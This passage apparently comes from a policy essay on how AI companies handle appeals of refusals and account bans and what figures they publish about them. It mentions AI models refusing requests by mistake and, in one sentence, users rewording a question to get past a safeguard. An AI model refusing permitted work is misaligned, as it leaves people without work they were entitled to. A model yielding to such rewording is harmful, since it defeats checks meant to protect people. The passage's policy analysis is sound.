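Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers missed, especially if users can challenge a single refusal as well as a ban. Anthropic has published how many bans users appealed and how many it overturned. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish similar figures. Companies should also record how long each appeal took, since a correct decision after a month may be little help to someone who needed the account for work.

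Companies also need to find out what users did next. Someone who rewords a question and gets an answer may have been blocked by mistake the first time or may have found a way around the safeguard, so the company has to look at the request itself. After a referral, the company needs a follow-up survey like the one suggested earlier. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published one.
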